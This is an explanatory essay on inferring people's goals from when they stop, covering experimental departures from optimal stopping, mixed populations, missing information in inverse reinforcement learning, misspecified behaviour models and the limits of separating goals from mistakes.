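Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent submits for approval but only 3 percent of its requests to take individual actions. Users may read plans carefully and approve most requests out of habit, or rejecting bad plans may prevent bad requests later. The rejection rates alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Later rates also won't be comparable with earlier ones once a new default replaces most requests with automatic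 checks.

To separate approval from the value of watching longer, a company could occasionally ask users whether they would let the agent finish if they couldn't interrupt it again. The user who expected the task to be worth −0.25 would say no, even though they let the agent continue when they can still interrupt it.

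## How do human departures from optimal stopping distort the inference?

Most of the inferences so far assume that people stop optimally, perhaps with some noise. Experiments can test this assumption because the experimenter sets the payoffs and can work out the optimal rule. People depart from that rule systematically, and an observer who ignores this will wrongly attribute those departures to people's goals.

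### Ten chances to buy a ticket

In *A Linear Threshold Model for Optimal Stopping Behavior*, Baumann, Singmann and colleagues (2020) asked 129 people to buy an airline ticket as cheaply as they could. Ticket prices appeared one at a time and followed a normal distribution with a mean of $180 and a standard deviation of $20. Participants could not go back to a ticket they had refused, and anyone who refused nine had to take the tenth. Participants learned the distribution before playing 200 rounds.

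Participants earned only 6 percent less than the best rule would have. On average they stopped at ticket 4.7, compared with 5.2 for the best rule. They accepted too readily early in the sequence, but from about the seventh ticket they were too slow to accept. The best rule accepts the ninth ticket if it costs less than $180, the average price of the tenth. The ninth ticket is that cheap half the time, but participants accepted it only 28 percent of the time.

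Suppose one person with a sharp cut-off produced that 28 percent. The cut-off would be about $168, so this person would refuse a $170 ticket and then pay $180 on average for the last one. An observer who assumes optimal stopping must conclude that seeing the last ticket is worth $12 to this person. To explain the early haste, the observer must also conclude that the person finds looking at tickets unpleasant.

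Baumann and colleagues propose a simpler explanation, that people relax their cut-off by the same amount at each step, whereas the best rule relaxes it slowly at first and then quickly. A model with cut-offs on a straight line, plus noise, fitted the choices about as well as a model with a separate cut-off for every position. They also tested a model based on *A Hierarchical Cognitive Threshold Model of Human Decision Making* (Guan, Lee and Vandekerckhove, 2015), in which a person's cut-offs differ from the best ones by a bias that grows or shrinks steadily along the sequence. That model failed a test of fit for 35 percent of participants, compared with 8 percent for the model with separate cut-offs.

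Assuming optimal stopping also leads to wrong predictions. In a second experiment, cheap tickets were rare for some participants and plentiful for others. It is optimal to search longer when cheap tickets are plentiful, but participants searched longer when they were rare.

Sin, Seon and colleagues (2021), in *Subjective optimality in finite sequential decision-making*, found that people stopped too late. Participants saw random numbers between 0 and 150 and earned the one they accepted. With one number left, the best rule is to accept anything above 75, however many numbers have gone before. Here, people who had started with two chances used an average cut-off of 79, those with five used 90, and those with ten used 93.5. Sin and colleagues suggest that people judge a number as a gain or a loss relative to what they expected, and that those with more chances expect more. If so, the participants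 were stopping optimally for their own goals. An observer who assumes that people value each number at the amount it pays would instead infer that they enjoy seeing the last number, and enjoy it more if they have already seen many.

### Three explanations for stopping early

The earlier example of hiring the best of 100 candidates is a secretary problem. The best rule is to pass over roughly the first 37 percent and then take the next candidate who beats them all. People tend to stop too soon. In *The effect of incentive structure on search in the secretary problem* (Hsiao and Kemp, 2020), students saw up to 20 offers per round. Those who earned money only for choosing the highest offer stopped at about the tenth on average, while the classical rule would have stopped at 13.6.

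Hsiao and Kemp describe a 1997 simulation by Seale and Rapoport, which came closer to people's behaviour when it included a search cost of 1 percent. But people might also stop early because they underestimate later offers or because their standards waver. Consider someone selling a car. The offers follow a normal distribution, and we measure them in standard deviations above the mean. Each extra offer costs the seller 0.112. The best rule is to accept anything above 0.84, which is one offer in five. This seller accepts one in four, and any of the following would explain it:

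| Explanation | What the seller would have to be like |
|---|---|
| Hidden cost | Finds each extra offer tiresome, at a further cost of about 0.04 |
| Mistaken belief | Expects offers to be 0.17 lower on average than they are |
| Wavering standards | Has a cut-off that averages 0.84 but varies between offers with a standard deviation of 0.75 |

A wavering cut-off shortens the search because middling offers are more common than high ones. Lowering the cut-off therefore adds more acceptable offers than raising it by the same amount removes.

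In all three cases the seller accepts each new offer with probability 0.25, so the length of the search has the same distribution, and the observer needs other data to choose between the explanations. A seller with wavering standards will sometimes refuse an offer and later accept a worse one, which the other two never do. To separate a hidden cost from a mistaken belief, the observer could ask the seller to predict the next offer, or double both the car's value and the stated cost. A fixed hidden cost would then matter half as much, and the cut-off would rise from 0.67 to 0.75 standard deviations, whereas a belief that is still wrong by the same proportion would leave it at 0.67.

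None of these explanations fully accounts for the ticket buyers' decisions. They had learned the distribution, so a mistaken belief is less likely, and a constant search cost would have made them accept too early at every position. Wording also affects when people stop. Hsiao and Kemp's participants stopped at 8.4 offers on average when the task was about selling houses and at 9.3 when it involved only numbers. An observer who assumed optimal stopping would infer a higher search cost for houses, although the payment schemes were the same.

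### Do people use thresholds?

Another way to detect wavering standards is to ask people for their thresholds in advance. *When to stop* (2020) collected a complete set of acceptance thresholds this way for some trials. But asking can change what people do. In *Setting and Adjusting Thresholds in an Optimal Stopping Task* (Bugbee and Gonzalez, 2025), 143 people tried to choose the highest of ten values. Those who had to state a threshold before each value stopped sooner and found the highest less often than those who simply chose. The success rate was 46 percent without stated thresholds, 38 percent with binding thresholds, and 34 percent with thresholds people could ignore.

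Participants who were free to ignore their thresholds followed them for only 21 percent of the values, and did better when they ignored them. Bugbee and Gonzalez conclude that people do not naturally decide by thresholds. The 21 percent is surprisingly low, since a coin toss would agree with any threshold half the time. The study's simulated decision makers set each threshold at the point where they were indifferent between stopping and continuing, yet followed it only 26 percent of the time. Participants may have misunderstood the thresholds, or the study's measure of agreement may be flawed. The differences between the groups do not depend on that measure.

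*Cognitive models of sequential choice in the optimal stopping task* gives a separate reason for doubt. It simulates 56 people with a program that remembers earlier rounds and chooses whichever action worked best in similar situations. The program has no thresholds, but its choices resemble people's, and fitting a threshold model like Guan and colleagues' to those choices produces thresholds similar to people's.

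An observer can still summarize behaviour with a fitted threshold, but if people rely on memory, their behaviour may change with experience. Baumann and colleagues found no improvement over 200 rounds. However, Goldstein, McAfee and colleagues (2020) studied thousands of players in *Learning To Stop Searching* and found that performance improved dramatically within a few rounds and soon became nearly optimal. An observer who pools early and late rounds could therefore mistake inexperience for a preference.

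### Mixed populations

Records often combine many people, each seen only once. Suppose they all have the same standing job offer. Half accept with probability 0.5 each month and half with probability 0.1, and these probabilities never change. In the first month, 30 percent accept. Because half of the quick group leaves but only a tenth of the slow group does, slow people make up 64 percent of those still waiting. The acceptance rate falls to 24 percent in the second month and 19 percent in the third, and approaches 10 percent over time.

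One person with stable payoffs would not produce these figures, so an observer who assumes they came from one person will infer that the payoffs are changing. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, the waiting gain inferred from the logit formula rises from −0.43 in the first month to −0.34 in the second and −0.24 in the third. The true waiting gains are −0.62 for the quick group and +0.12 for the slow group in every month.

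The observer can detect the mixture by following the same people through a second offer. Those who accepted the first offer in its first month are mostly quick, and 43 percent of them accept the second offer in its first month, compared with 24 percent of those who waited. If everyone had the same changing payoffs, 30 percent of each group would accept the second offer in its first month.

Pooling data from quick and slow people can also hide changes in individual behaviour. In Heidhues and Strack's model, each person's completion rate rises towards a deadline, with or without present bias, but the overall rate may not rise because the quick people finish early and leave the pool.

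### Signs missing from the records

Suppose a clinician takes patients off a drug as soon as an unrecorded sign appears at the bedside. The sign appears on 40 percent of days in older patients and 10 percent in younger ones. To an observer who has only the records, the clinician seems to stop at random, and sooner when the patient is older. The logit rule gives the option of continuing treatment a value of 0.9λ for older patients and 2.3λ for younger ones, so the clinician appears to care less about treating older patients, despite applying the same rule to everyone. The payoff shocks in the logit model can represent hidden information only if the distribution of that information does not depend on anything in the records, such as age.

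Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose a way to measure how much information might be missing from the records of experts' decisions. They assume the decisions were nearly optimal and look for the smallest change to the records that would make the decisions appear so.

Benac and colleagues' method first uses the records to learn the single reward function that best explains everyone's decisions. It then holds that function fixed and adjusts the rewards for each patient, keeping the adjustments as small as it can while explaining the decisions that the shared function does not. Each adjustment is a set of bumps that raise or lower the reward for an action near particular recorded states, and its size is the sum of the bumps' absolute heights. They fix the height that each unit of adjustment produces,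 because otherwise the method could make the adjustments tiny and multiply their effect, which would make their size meaningless.

A test used simulated travellers whose left or right turns depended on information missing from the records. When one turn depended on a hidden fact, the average adjustment required was 1.2. When two turns depended on two independent hidden facts, it was 2.7, but when a single hidden fact determined both turns, it was 1.1. The measure therefore tracked the amount of missing information rather than the number of puzzling turns.

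They then applied the method to simulated chemotherapy decisions and to real decisions about treating low blood pressure in intensive care, hiding different parts of the records:

| Setting | What the method could see | Decisions matched before adjustment | Decisions matched after adjustment | Average size of adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemotherapy | All but one measurement | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
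| Chemotherapy | Two tissue measurements and time | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Chemotherapy | Time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | All recorded measurements | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Time and weakly predictive measurements | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

As expected, hiding useful measurements increased the adjustment, while hiding weak ones barely changed it. The improvement in matched decisions is less informative, because the method fits each patient's adjustment to the same decisions it then explains.

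The size of the adjustment measures missing information only if the doctors were right. If two doctors disagree about the best treatment, or one of them makes mistakes, the method will count that as missing information too. Benac and colleagues say that which reading to choose depends on whether one trusts the data collection or the doctors' expertise. To test whether information is missing, the observer would have to start recording the sign that the doctors are suspected of using and see whether it predicts their decisions.

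### When a wrong model still gives a usable reward

A wrong model of behaviour can still yield a usable reward. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* counts a learned reward as usable if it has the same optimal policies as the true one, and works out which errors in each standard model still meet this condition.

The Boltzmann-rational model is the most tolerant. It assumes that the log-odds of waiting are proportional to the advantage of waiting over stopping, calculated as if the person will choose perfectly from the next step on. The logit rule in earlier sections also allows for noise in those later choices. An observer who uses the Boltzmann-rational model will learn a usable reward exactly when the person actually has some chance of taking every action and is most likely to take the best one.

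For stopping, this means the person must stop more than half the time when stopping is best, and less than half the time when waiting is best. The exact probabilities don't matter, because the model treats the more frequent action as the better one. A car seller whose standards waver symmetrically around the right cut-off passes this test. The ticket buyers fail it because, at the ninth ticket, they accepted prices between the 30th and 50th percentiles less than half the time, although accepting was best. A program that learned its objective from them would refuse a $176 ticket and then pay $180 on average for the last one.

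The other standard models are less robust. If the observer assumes exact optimality, any error can distort the inference. The logit rule is robust to a wrong noise scale but to only a few other errors, and confusing it with the Boltzmann-rational model can reverse the conclusion. One example is the person who accepts a standing job offer with probability 0.2 each month, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1. Under the logit rule, the waiting gain is −0.06, so without noise the person should accept at once. Under the Boltzmann-rational model, waiting must be better than accepting by log 4 = 1.39. Someone who plans perfectly from next month on would then wait forever, so the waiting gain is 1.39 × (1 − 0.9) = +0.14 a month, and the best plan is never to accept.

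None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or transition law. The 2022 paper suggested that small errors in these would presumably lead to similar policies, but left the question open. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the size of errors and concludes that even a slightly wrong model of behaviour can make the inferred reward very wrong. For example, suppose someone deliberately stops once in 10,000 visits to a state but also presses the wrong button once in 1,000. These slips change only one decision in 1,000, but they lower the option value inferred from the logit rule from 9.2λ to 6.8λ.

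### Goals or mistakes?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer who tries to learn a person's mistakes and goals together cannot separate the two from behaviour alone. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. For every reward function, some planner produces the observed behaviour, since a planner can ignore the reward.

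Suppose a job seeker pays 0.08 per offer and accepts any offer above 0.5. Someone who cares only about the job and the payment would do best with a cut-off of 0.6. This person may want a good job but search too little, or may plan perfectly but find searching unpleasant. They may have no goal and just follow the rule "accept above 0.5". Or they may want the opposite of what they seem to want and always choose the worst plan for getting it. Watching the person in more markets need not help, because each of these explanations can be extended to fit whatever they do there.

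Choosing the simplest explanation is unlikely to pick out the realistic one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward. Running the planner on the reward produces the behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. The explanation with no goal is barely longer than that, because its planner just outputs the behaviour. A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it also has to specify which parts of the behaviour come from goals and which from biases. It is also about as long as its reverse, since a program needs only a few extra symbols to flip the sign of the reward and make the planner seek the worst outcome.

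A preference for simplicity therefore tends to favour the empty explanation over the realistic one, and doesn't distinguish the realistic one from its opposite. The argument is partly informal. Program length depends on the programming language, and some contrived languages would make the realistic explanation the shortest.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions", which observation alone cannot supply. But these assumptions can be modest. For example, assuming that people usually do roughly what is best for them rules out the job seeker who wants the opposite. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, which suggests that they already share some such assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann also mention work that learns the planner by assuming that it is close to noisily rational, or by training on examples of how people plan.

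Experiments with known payoffs can provide such examples. Suppose the job seeker's cut-off of 0.5 comes from an experiment where we assume they care only about the money. Their cut-off is then 0.1 below the best one, 0.6. In a real market with an unknown search cost, the same person accepts anything above 0.4. If we treat that cut-off as optimal, we infer a cost of (1 − 0.4)²/2 = 0.18 per offer. If the person's cut-off is always 0.1 too low, the best cut-off is 0.5 and the cost is 0.125. If it is always a sixth too low, the best cut-off is 0.48 and the cost is 0.135.

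Applying either correction changes the answer much more than switching from one to the other. But both assume that people err in the same direction in every market, whereas Baumann and colleagues' ticket buyers searched too long when cheap tickets were rare and too little when they were plentiful. The observer would need experiments in several kinds of market to learn which correction applies.
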